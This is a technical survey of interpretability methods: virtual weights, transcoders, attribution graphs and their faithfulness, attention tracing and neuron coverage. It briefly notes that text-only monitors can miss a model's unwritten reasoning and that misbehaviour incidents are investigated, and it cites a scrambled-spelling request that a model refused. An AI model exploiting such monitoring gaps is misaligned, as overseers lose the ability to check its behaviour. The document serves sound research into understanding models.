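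| From | To | Route | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions | Logits | Direct | 21.0 million |
| Tokens and positions | Features | Direct | 21.0 million |
| Features | Logits | Direct | 16.8 million |
| Tokens and positions | Logits | Through four heads | 83.9 million |
| Tokens and positions | Features | Through four heads | 83.9 million |
| Tokens and positions | Attention scores | In four heads | 104.9 million |

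The total is about 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. The expanded model computes the same output as the original once the team adds the transcoder's error as a separate term.

The model can complete words such as ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter. After "IN", it correctly predicts "E", although none of the three routes to the output scores "E" highest. The highest-scoring token is " Mrs" for the direct route, "ely" for attention, and "ATION" for the MLP. "E" ranks first overall because all three routes give it a fairly high score.

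The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any logit goes to "utions", the end of words such as "solutions". This token never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect the weight has there makes the prediction worse. The likely cause is that all 21 million direct weights from tokens and positions to logits pass through the stream's 256 dimensions, so they can't all be set independently. A poorly trained transcoder can't be responsible, because both ends of the connection are tokens.

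### Measuring what a virtual weight does

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. If $a$ is the list of changes that a weight makes to the logits and $p$ the model's output probabilities, then

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}_p(a)\right],$$

where the average runs over positions in a body of text. This approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight that leads straight to one logit $j$, from a source with activation $s$, it reduces to

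$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\right].$$

Helpfulness measures how much worse the model becomes when the researchers remove the weight. A language model's loss at a position is $-\log p_t$, where $t$ is the token that actually comes next, and its unit is the nat. For a weight that leads to logit $j$, the average change in loss is

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[m\,s\,w + \log\left(1 - p_j + p_j\, e^{-sw}\right)\right],$$

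where $m$ is 1 if $j$ is the right token and 0 otherwise. The first term is the cost of no longer raising the right answer, and the second is the gain from no longer raising a wrong one.

Two weights of the same size can differ in how much they affect the loss. In an invented example, each weight raises a token's logit by 2. The first weight's token has a probability of 50% and is correct half the time. The weight's effectiveness is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 0.25 = 0.5$, and removing it raises the loss by 0.43 nats on average. The second weight's token has a probability of 0.01% and is never correct. That weight's effectiveness is 0.0002, and removing it lowers the loss by 0.00009 nats.

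The weight from "IN" to "utions" resembles the second. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other routes push "utions" down so far that the extra score hardly matters. Sorting by effectiveness removes it from the top of the list and moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which is even more common after "IN".

The largest virtual weights are sometimes helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they lead to Chinese punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But for a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights lead to Arabic script. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

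The weights of another feature, which activates on line breaks in lists of code declarations, are misleading in a different way. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but these have almost no net effect. They arrive both directly and through attention, and when one goes up the other goes down by almost the same amount, so their effects cancel, as they did for the texture detectors that Voss and colleagues found in InceptionV1. The weight from the line-break token itself is small. The feature activates mainly because of attention to nearby code such as "public". Line breaks and other whitespace receive similar amounts of this input, but negative direct weights from the other whitespace tokens prevent the feature from activating on them.

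To see how general this is, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six groups. Those with almost no effectiveness had almost no helpfulness either. Among weights of intermediate effectiveness, some were helpful and some harmful, and effectiveness didn't predict which. The most effective weights were all helpful, and the best of them in each group had at least ten times the effectiveness of any harmful weight. Training had evidently corrected the most harmful errors and left many small ones in place.

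### Why the model stays dense

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them would leave a small model that people could read. Removing the least effective weights first does work well up to a point. The model's loss on new text is 3.38 nats, and it rises as follows:

| Virtual weights kept | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.011 |
| 15% | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights first does much more damage. But 15% of 331 million is about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. With only 1% of the weights kept, the expanded model is about as large as the original, and its performance is badly degraded.

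A better score probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, and the share is still in the tens of percent when counting only statistically clear cases. Most of these help very little. About 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, and 13.6% account for 99%. A reader who settled for 90% would still have to interpret around 8 million weights in a one-layer model, assuming that the effects of removing many weights add up, which they may not.

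Turner and colleagues blame the choice of units. Suppose the model has learned that tokens that end a word are followed by tokens that begin one. With a thousand tokens of each kind, this rule takes a million token-to-token weights, but it would take only one weight between the groups "ends a word" and "begins a word". All million weights are helpful, so no filter should remove them. The team suspects that a better set of units would make the model sparse, but they did not find one. Some features in their transcoder still respond to several unrelated things. A separate line of research develops methods for learning how to divide the weights themselves.

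### Exact weights and unreliable shortlists

The complete set of weights is exact and covers every input. In that respect it is more like the bytes of a binary than the report of a static analysis. Soundness is a property of the conclusions someone draws from the weights, and people who interpret a network this way usually look at a list of the largest weights.

Such a list can be badly wrong, even for the five features. Suppose they occur only one at a time, with activations up to 4, and an analyst keeps every virtual weight larger than 0.5 in magnitude. The list then contains the five weights of 1 and the ten of −0.81, but not the ten of 0.31. The weights of −0.81 never matter, because each only pushes down a target that wasn't going to fire. The weights of 0.31 do matter, because an activation of 4 makes the neighbours' targets fire. The list therefore has ten false alarms and ten misses,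 so it is not a sound over-approximation. Changing the cut-off can't fix this, because any cut-off low enough to include the weights of 0.31 also includes those of −0.81.

Turner and colleagues found both kinds of error. Ranking weights by size puts "utions" at the top for "IN" and hides the more important "E". Sorting by effectiveness gives a better list, but it requires running the model. The team computed effectiveness over about 537 million tokens and estimated the helpfulness of randomly sampled weights over a billion, because the same weight helps in some places and hurts in others. The result describes the weights as used on that text. In a document where "utions" often followed "IN", that weight would be helpful.

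Weights are worth reading because they apply to every input. Selecting a shortlist makes them readable, but the quality of the shortlist depends on the inputs used to make it, so the analyst gives up that coverage. Ameisen and colleagues made a similar tradeoff when they reweighted connections by how often features are active together, which helped them read a circuit for adding small numbers.

Interference is closer to a small bug that other code usually corrects than to a false alarm about a program. An infeasible path never runs, whereas the weight from "IN" to "utions" changes a logit every time "IN" is the current token. Connections between features that are never active together are a better match for infeasible paths. Ameisen and colleagues found many such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, over millions of tokens. Those tokens are in effect a test suite, so they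 can't show that no prompt activates both features.

### Connections through attention

A list of direct virtual weights has another kind of gap, even if it is complete. Features at different positions can affect each other only through attention. For a source at position $j$ and a target at position $i$, the contribution through one head is

$$a_s \; A^h_{ij} \; \left(W_O^h W_V^h d_s\right) \cdot e_t .$$

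Only the last factor can be calculated from the weights. Two features can have a direct virtual weight of zero and still be strongly connected whenever the right head attends to the right position.

Turner and colleagues could include these connections because their model has a single layer. In a deeper model, the number of routes multiplies at each attention layer, because a vector can stay in the stream or pass through one of the heads. With 12 layers of 12 heads, there are $13^{12}$ routes, about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$, not counting those through an MLP.

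A feature can also influence where a later head attends, and tables of contributions to features or logits don't record this. Elhage and colleagues found that their two-layer models depend on this kind of influence. These models develop induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that it will come next. To find the right position, the second-layer head uses information that a first-layer head has copied from each position to the next. The first head therefore changes the second head's attention scores. Expanding those scores in terms of tokens gives a sum of terms that involve the first layer's attention, so calculating them requires a prompt.

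### Networks built for reading

Since ordinary networks are hard to read from their weights, some researchers have changed the networks. In an ordinary MLP, a neuron's weights matter only when the neuron is active, which depends on the whole input. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues study a different kind in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A bilinear neuron takes two weighted sums of its input $x$ and multiplies them. One output of such a layer is therefore

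$$\sum_k c_k\,(g_k \cdot x)(h_k \cdot x) = x^T B\, x, \qquad B = \sum_k c_k\, g_k h_k^T,$$

where $g_k$ and $h_k$ are the neuron's two sets of weights and $c_k$ is its effect on the output. The matrix $B$ describes this output exactly for every input, with no conditions about which neurons are on. It can also reveal structure that the neurons conceal. A neuron that multiplies $x_1 + x_2$ by $x_1 - x_2$ seems to mix the two inputs, but the product is $x_1^2 - x_2^2$, which treats them separately. The eigenvectors of $B$ (after averaging it with its transpose) provide this simpler form automatically.

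This removes the problem of the nonlinearity but not the problem of interference. If the input is a sum of features $f_1, f_2, \dots$ with activations $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the output contains a term $a_i a_j\, f_i^T B f_j$ for every pair, including pairs that never occur together. With more features than dimensions, many of these terms can be non-zero without serving any purpose. The change also leaves the attention layers as they were.

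In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train transformers while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few inputs and outputs. For each of several simple tasks, they then prune the model down to the part that the task requires. The remaining circuits are sometimes small enough to draw on a whiteboard, and their neurons and residual-stream dimensions often correspond to natural concepts, with few connections between them. In a post of the same title, the team stresses that the circuits are global and do not depend on a particular example.

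Gao argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that training a model to have sparse weights is a straightforward way to be sure that it has no interference weights. But sparser weights make a model less capable as well as easier to interpret, according to the abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Such models are also so expensive to train that the team doubts anyone will ever build a frontier model this way. The method produces new networks rather than explaining the weights of existing ones.

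How readable are the weights that remain? Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested them one by one. For each weight, they set it to zero, found the places in a body of text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function to predict those places. They then removed the weight everywhere except where the function $f$ is true, and calculated

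$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0},$$

where $\text{CE}_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $\text{CE}_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight and $\text{CE}_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where $f$ is true. A good description has a recovery near 1, while restoring the weight only where $f$ is false recovers almost nothing. To pass, a function had to recover at least 75%, its opposite at most 25%, and it could be true at no more than half of all positions. One weight in the Python model of Gao and colleagues passed with the description that the current token is "import" or "from", which recovered 100%.

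Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied the test to that model and three others. Two of these, one sparse and one dense, came from Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) and were trained on a collection of simple stories. The third was Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. The strictest test used ten samples of new text and counted a weight only if its average score was reliably high.

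| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to non-zero MLP weights. Sparse training clearly helps, but most non-zero weights in the sparse models still fail the strictest test. (The abstract gives a higher range, 12 to 31%.) The rates also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the functions, though the order of the four models stays the same. Some failures may be due to the test itself, because a short function of nearby tokens can't express a condition such as being inside an open quotation. A function that passes predicts when a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight computes.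 Writing and checking these functions also required running the model on text, even though each one describes a single weight in a network designed to be readable.

Drori replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues but raises a more basic problem, presenting evidence that the pruned circuits can be unfaithful, meaning that they use a different mechanism from the full model. Pruning looks for a small set of weights that performs well on a narrow task. If the task is narrow enough, several mechanisms may give the right answers, and the smallest needn't be the one the full model uses. Turner and Wu supervised this work, and their paper cites it as a warning against judging circuits only by their size and performance. The weights of a sparse network are still exact, but Drori questions the step of picking out the few that supposedly matter. The same step fails when someone lists the largest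 virtual weights of a dense network.

### Prospects for a complete description

The laboratories that did much of this research have become less ambitious. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems with more direct practical value. Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team historically aimed to fully understand a network's mechanisms by breaking it down into interpretable components, but that over the past year it has shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

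A complete account has proved difficult, but Lindsey also cites urgency. Models now do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so monitors that read only the text may miss problems. There have also been incidents of misbehaviour to investigate, and these investigations often depend on what a model was computing when it acted. A list of everything the weights could do wouldn't directly show what happened in that one run.

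Some researchers think the original aim may still be achievable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata presents the working hypothesis that superposition was the wrong explanation for most polysemantic neurons. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. For Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, a preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct activations. If these results hold up, analysts may not need a separate dictionary of features to identify a network's variables.

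Elhage and colleagues calculate that in a typical 50-layer transformer, the neurons in each half of the network outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about a hundred to one. Every direct connection between the two halves passes through that stream. Even if each neuron had a single clear meaning, the table of virtual weights between the halves could have only about a hundredth as many independent rows as there are neurons in each half, so interference could still produce many connections like the one from "IN" to "utions".

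## What an attribution graph says about one prompt

A shortlist of weights depends on the inputs used to make it, so someone interested in one prompt may do better to study that prompt directly. The simplest method is to record every number the network computes on it. This record is as exact as a recorded run of a program, but it is nearly unreadable. In GPT2-small, the MLP neurons alone produce 36,864 activations per token (3,072 in each of 12 layers).

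An attribution graph is an interpretation of this record in terms of the features of a transcoder, which substitutes for the network. The graph describes the transcoder exactly, but it describes the network only as far as the two work in the same way.

### Building the substitute

Ameisen and colleagues start with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to later layers as well as their own. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the estimated MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

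$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^k.$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The largest transcoder for the team's 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

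Replacing all the MLPs with these estimates gives the replacement model, which matched the original on only half of the test prompts. Errors in early layers change what later layers read, so errors can build up. To study a single prompt, the team therefore makes a corrected version called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record the error $y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$ (the real MLP output minus the estimate) at every layer and position, and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention proportions and the denominators in the normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream before a layer reads it, at their recorded values.

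The local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly on that prompt, but it would do so with any transcoder, however bad. Even if no features were active, the error terms would supply every MLP output and the match would still be exact.

### From activations to edges

Once the team has frozen attention and normalisation, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. The input $h_t$ that a target $t$ receives is therefore a plain sum over its sources, which are features, tokens and error terms. For a source feature $s$ with activation $a_s$, the edge is

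$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}.$$

The weight $w_{s \to t}$ sums the contributions of all routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The direct route contributes the virtual weight, while the contribution of a route through a head also depends on the prompt's attention proportions.

Suppose a target feature has a threshold of 1. A feature at the same position has an activation of 2 and a virtual weight of 0.4 to the target, so its edge is 0.8. Another feature, at an earlier position, has an activation of 3 and reaches the target through one attention head. The fixed part of this connection is 0.6, and the head puts half of its attention on the earlier position, so the edge is $3 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$. An error term contributes −0.2. The total is 1.5, which is above the threshold, so the target activates. If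 the head put only 10% of its attention on the earlier position, the second edge would be 0.18 and the total would be 0.78, so the target would stay inactive.

Dunefsky and colleagues point out that without transcoders, even the direct route would have no fixed part. The attribution of an earlier feature $z$ to a later feature $z'$ through the original MLP would be $z \cdot \partial z'/\partial z$, and this derivative depends on which neurons are active.

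### An acronym, step by step

In one example, Ameisen and colleagues study how a model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". They trace backwards from the output, computing the edges into each important node and then the edges into its sources. Three of the active features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this completion, and all three features lead to the same later nodes, so they group the features by hand into one "supernode".

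The simplified graph has three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for saying that word's first letter in the right place. These promote a "say DAG" feature and the output. Other features that respond to acronyms and to an N at the start of one also promote the output. "National" has little influence, perhaps because it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph doesn't explain.

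The team tested this account on the original model by setting groups of features to the negative of their recorded values. Suppressing a word's features also suppressed the features for its first letter. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened a "say DA_" group, as the graph predicted.

The labels in such a graph are human judgements and can be wrong. In the team's study of addition, one feature detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The team at first thought it represented a sum ending in 5, because the examples they were reading fit both descriptions.

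### Pruning and scoring

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers remove the parts that matter least. To find these, they take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to one. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, then

$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

gives the combined strength of all paths between any two nodes. By default they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Taking absolute values means that a feature that suppresses the output counts as much as one that promotes it.

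Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features instead of errors. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens. In a chain of three nodes that each get 20% of their input from errors, completeness is 80%, but the replacement score is $0.8^3$, or 51%.

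In one representative graph, for a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open library for making these graphs, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement scores of about 0.8 for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

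Pruning lowers the scores, because removed nodes count as errors. The results for another acronym, "IASG", were:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The graph a person reads is therefore less complete than the one the method first produces. Simplified diagrams leave out even more, and the team does not score them.

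### The right output from the wrong mechanism

A high score shows that influence in the graph flows through features. It doesn't show that the network computes anything corresponding to them. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example. A network takes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

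A transcoder trained on random lists learns the same solution. Olah then made about 5% of the training data a single repeated list, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises this list and produces all three ones together. Using one feature instead of three reduces the sparsity penalty, but the network has no unit that does this.

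The difference appears when an input changes. Suppose the extra feature's activation is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, which is 1 on the repeated list, and that it alone produces the transcoder's first three outputs. If $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0.5, the network's first three outputs change from (1, 1, 1) to (0.5, 1, 1), while the transcoder's change to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

An attribution graph for the repeated list would have no errors and perfect scores, yet it would connect each of the three outputs to two inputs that have no effect on it. A recorded run of a program can't contain false alarms like these, because everything in it happened. So the premise that attribution graphs are exact for their prompt is false, although it holds for the activations behind them.

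Olah suggests fixing this by training the transcoder to match both the MLP's output and its Jacobian (the table of how much each output changes with each input). In the toy model this removed the extra feature, though it left some others slightly distorted. A perfect match may not be desirable in a real network, since superposition probably blurs the Jacobian too. Olah describes the note as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims.

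Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps in the model's computation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read and is harmless if later layers only amplify the same information. But Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other over several layers, and the merged graph doesn't show this.

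The training penalty encourages such merging. It depends on the length of all of a feature's output vectors joined end to end, so a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers counts as having length 3. Its penalty is at most three times that of a feature that writes one such vector to a single layer, whereas nine separate features would incur nine times the penalty. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this in a toy model of Boolean logic, where the true computation is known. The transcoder could rewrite a circuit of several steps as a sum of one-step circuits with the same output. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but the two types of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different mechanisms for the same behaviour.

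Which features a transcoder learns also depends partly on chance. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many features, especially in late layers, closely match a single neuron of the original model. The rest vary more between training runs and don't match the MLP's Jacobian. In one transcoder with about 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a strong match in a second training run, and 7,600 of those were neuron-like. Two graphs of the same prompt, built with transcoders from different training runs, could therefore have quite different nodes, even though the model's recorded activations would be identical.

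Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear map to correct their output. This replacement model matched the original model's output probabilities more closely than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. But in attribution graphs, neurons had lower replacement scores than one family of transcoders. Ranking substitutes by replacement score can therefore favour one that matches the original's output probabilities less closely.

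### Experiments on the original model

Since the scores can't establish whether a mechanism is real, researchers change features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and direct connections that bypass Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because the output changed in the specific way the graph predicted.

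Other predictions are less precise. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have made it answer 92, but it answered 91.

In a more systematic test, Ameisen and colleagues took the graphs for 20 prompts and ablated every feature in them, one at a time. They compared the graph's estimate of each feature's influence on later features with the measured change in those features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two orderings agree perfectly. Influence was also a better predictor of how much an ablation changed the model's output than a feature's activation or its direct edge to the output.

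This is a fairly good result, but the test is lenient in some respects. It ignores signs, so an edge that wrongly shows promotion instead of suppression would still count as a success. The team also froze attention during the ablations, which nearly guarantees that direct effects will agree with the graph. The test is informative mainly about indirect effects, where a change in A affects C through B.

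Effects like these are harder to predict across many layers. In another experiment, the team made the same small changes to the local replacement model and the original, with attention frozen in both, and compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so they pointed in broadly the same direction. The differences compounded in later layers. The sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions, and larger transcoders did worse.

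Many interventions also have to be stronger than the graph suggests. Setting a feature to zero is often not enough to change the output, so researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original value. In the acronym example, setting the "say _A" feature alone to −1 times its original value had little effect, but setting it to −5 times that value had a visible one. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of the mechanism, and that the rest keeps working when they switch the features off.

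Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. The case studies in their paper come from these successes, and even they capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A graph can be correct and still not answer the question someone had, so the estimate doesn't measure how accurate the graphs are.

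### Why attention went where it did

Freezing attention leaves out part of the computation, and for some prompts that part is the important one. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Similarly, when the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph shows that it answered "B" because it attended to the "B" in the question, but not how it identified B as the correct answer.

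Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by breaking down the score $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$ that a head gives position $j$ from position $i$. If $x_i$ is a sum of feature vectors $v_s$ with activations $a_s$, and $x_j$ a sum of feature vectors $u_t$ with activations $b_t$, then

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{s,t} a_s\, b_t\, \left(v_s^T W_Q^T W_K u_t\right) + \dots,$$

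where the dots stand for terms that involve biases and errors. Each term shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 such pairs, so the researchers sort them by size.

Researchers also need to know which heads carried a particular edge. A transcoder graph doesn't show this, because a single edge can combine a vast number of chains of heads. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that no edge passes through more than one head in sequence. But the edges then run through the original MLPs, so they are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt in question.

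For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method found two stages. First, attention heads at "Sally" attend to "Aunt", because features for first names match features for titles that precede names. This marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Then, at the end of the prompt, other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from those the relevant heads could match at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

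In the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to "correct answer" features. Moving these features to another option changed the model's answer. The graph suggests that the features arise from a combination of "1945" and "end of World War 2", but error terms obscured the details.

Kamath and colleagues also found an unexpected mechanism. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attended to "banana" if the colour in the question fit, and others if it didn't. The model did not appear to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

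Even a complete breakdown of a position's score doesn't fully explain how much attention it gets, because positions compete for attention. If two positions have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets 88% of the attention. Adding a third with a score of 3 reduces that to 26%, although the first position's score hasn't changed. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find which competing positions matter.

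Another approach is to make attention simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model attend to fewer positions. Accounting for 90% of the attribution took on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained GPT-2 than in the original. However, the resulting graphs describe the retrained model, not the original. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) instead replaces the attention layers with a sparse substitute, much as transcoders replace MLPs. Combined with transcoders, the substitute recovered the induction circuit of a two-layer transformer, but that transformer was too limited to show much else.

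### Features that stayed off

Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes answers a question because a feature is inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found that it has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default when it acts as an assistant. Features for familiar people and for questions with known answers switch these "can't answer" features off. This may be why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about an invented Michael Batkin. The same mechanism can also cause errors. When asked to name a paper by a researcher whose name it recognised, the model gave one that the researcher had not written.

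An attribution graph of the Michael Jordan prompt doesn't show this suppression. A feature with zero activation contributes nothing to later features, since $0 \times w = 0$. The graph includes only active features, so it omits both the suppressed feature and whatever suppressed it. Recorded runs of programs have the same gap. If a check passes, the error handler never runs, and the trace doesn't show what it would have done.

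Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect that it matters. Finding it is difficult because only about one in 128,000 of the features for Claude 3.5 Haiku is active on a given token. Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of similar prompts, such as the two Michaels, and looked for features that were active in at least one of them. This works when someone can think of the right comparison. They also suggest searching for features that would become active if a single other feature were ablated.

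### Errors that nobody can interpret

Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing a path backward stops at the first error term it reaches. In one example, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku, in scrambled spelling and capitals, for an office macro that searches for passwords, and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words are error terms, which makes it impossible to trace what triggered the refusal.

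An attribution graph is less informative for an unusual prompt, probably because the transcoder saw little similar text in training. The recorded activations are still as exact as they are for an ordinary prompt. Unusual prompts are often the ones that need investigating, so Lindsey and colleagues caution that if their method finds no problem, this is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

Better transcoders reduce the errors slowly. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base in which the number of active features in each layer varies by token while the total stays fixed. This left 27.07% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27.64% when every layer had the same number. The unexplained share was highest in the middle layers, exceeding 40% in layers 15 to 19 when every layer had the same number. In Ameisen and colleagues' models, the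 more abstract features are common in the middle layers.

Building the graph from the model's original neurons avoids the transcoder's errors. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and also automates the grouping and labelling. For each neuron in the graph, it calculates how much each input token contributed to the neuron and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. It then groups neurons with similar profiles of contributions. One language model proposes descriptions, and another tries to predict the profiles from them.

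This pipeline recovered groups such as "Texas" and "say Austin" on questions about state capitals, which people had already found by hand. The correlation between predicted and actual input contributions was about 0.77 for automatic descriptions and 0.78 for human ones. For output contributions, it was 0.81 for automatic descriptions and 0.65 for human ones. Automatic descriptions make the labels less dependent on one person's judgement, but the graph still doesn't explain attention, because the method ignores influence on where heads attend. The method also treats each neuron's nonlinearity as a constant multiplier fitted to the current input. Removing the transcoder therefore also removes the fixed weights between features, so the edge strengths apply only to that prompt.

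## What a set of prompts leaves unseen

The fourth premise of the argument from analogy was that an attribution graph provides information only about its own prompt. If so, an analyst with a set of graphs needs to know how much of the model's behaviour the set misses. Someone testing a program can at least count the lines and branches that never ran. But a transformer runs every layer on every input, so the first prompt already executes all the code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports that in most of the networks tested, a single random input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

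A coverage measure for a network therefore has to count something that varies between inputs. Researchers have tried counting active neurons, active features, and regions of the space of possible inputs or activations.

### Active neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold $t$:

$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|},$$

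where $T$ is the set of test inputs and $N$ the set of neurons. The idea is that a neuron with an output of zero has no influence on later neurons, much like a line of code that didn't run. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the measure as the counterpart of statement coverage.

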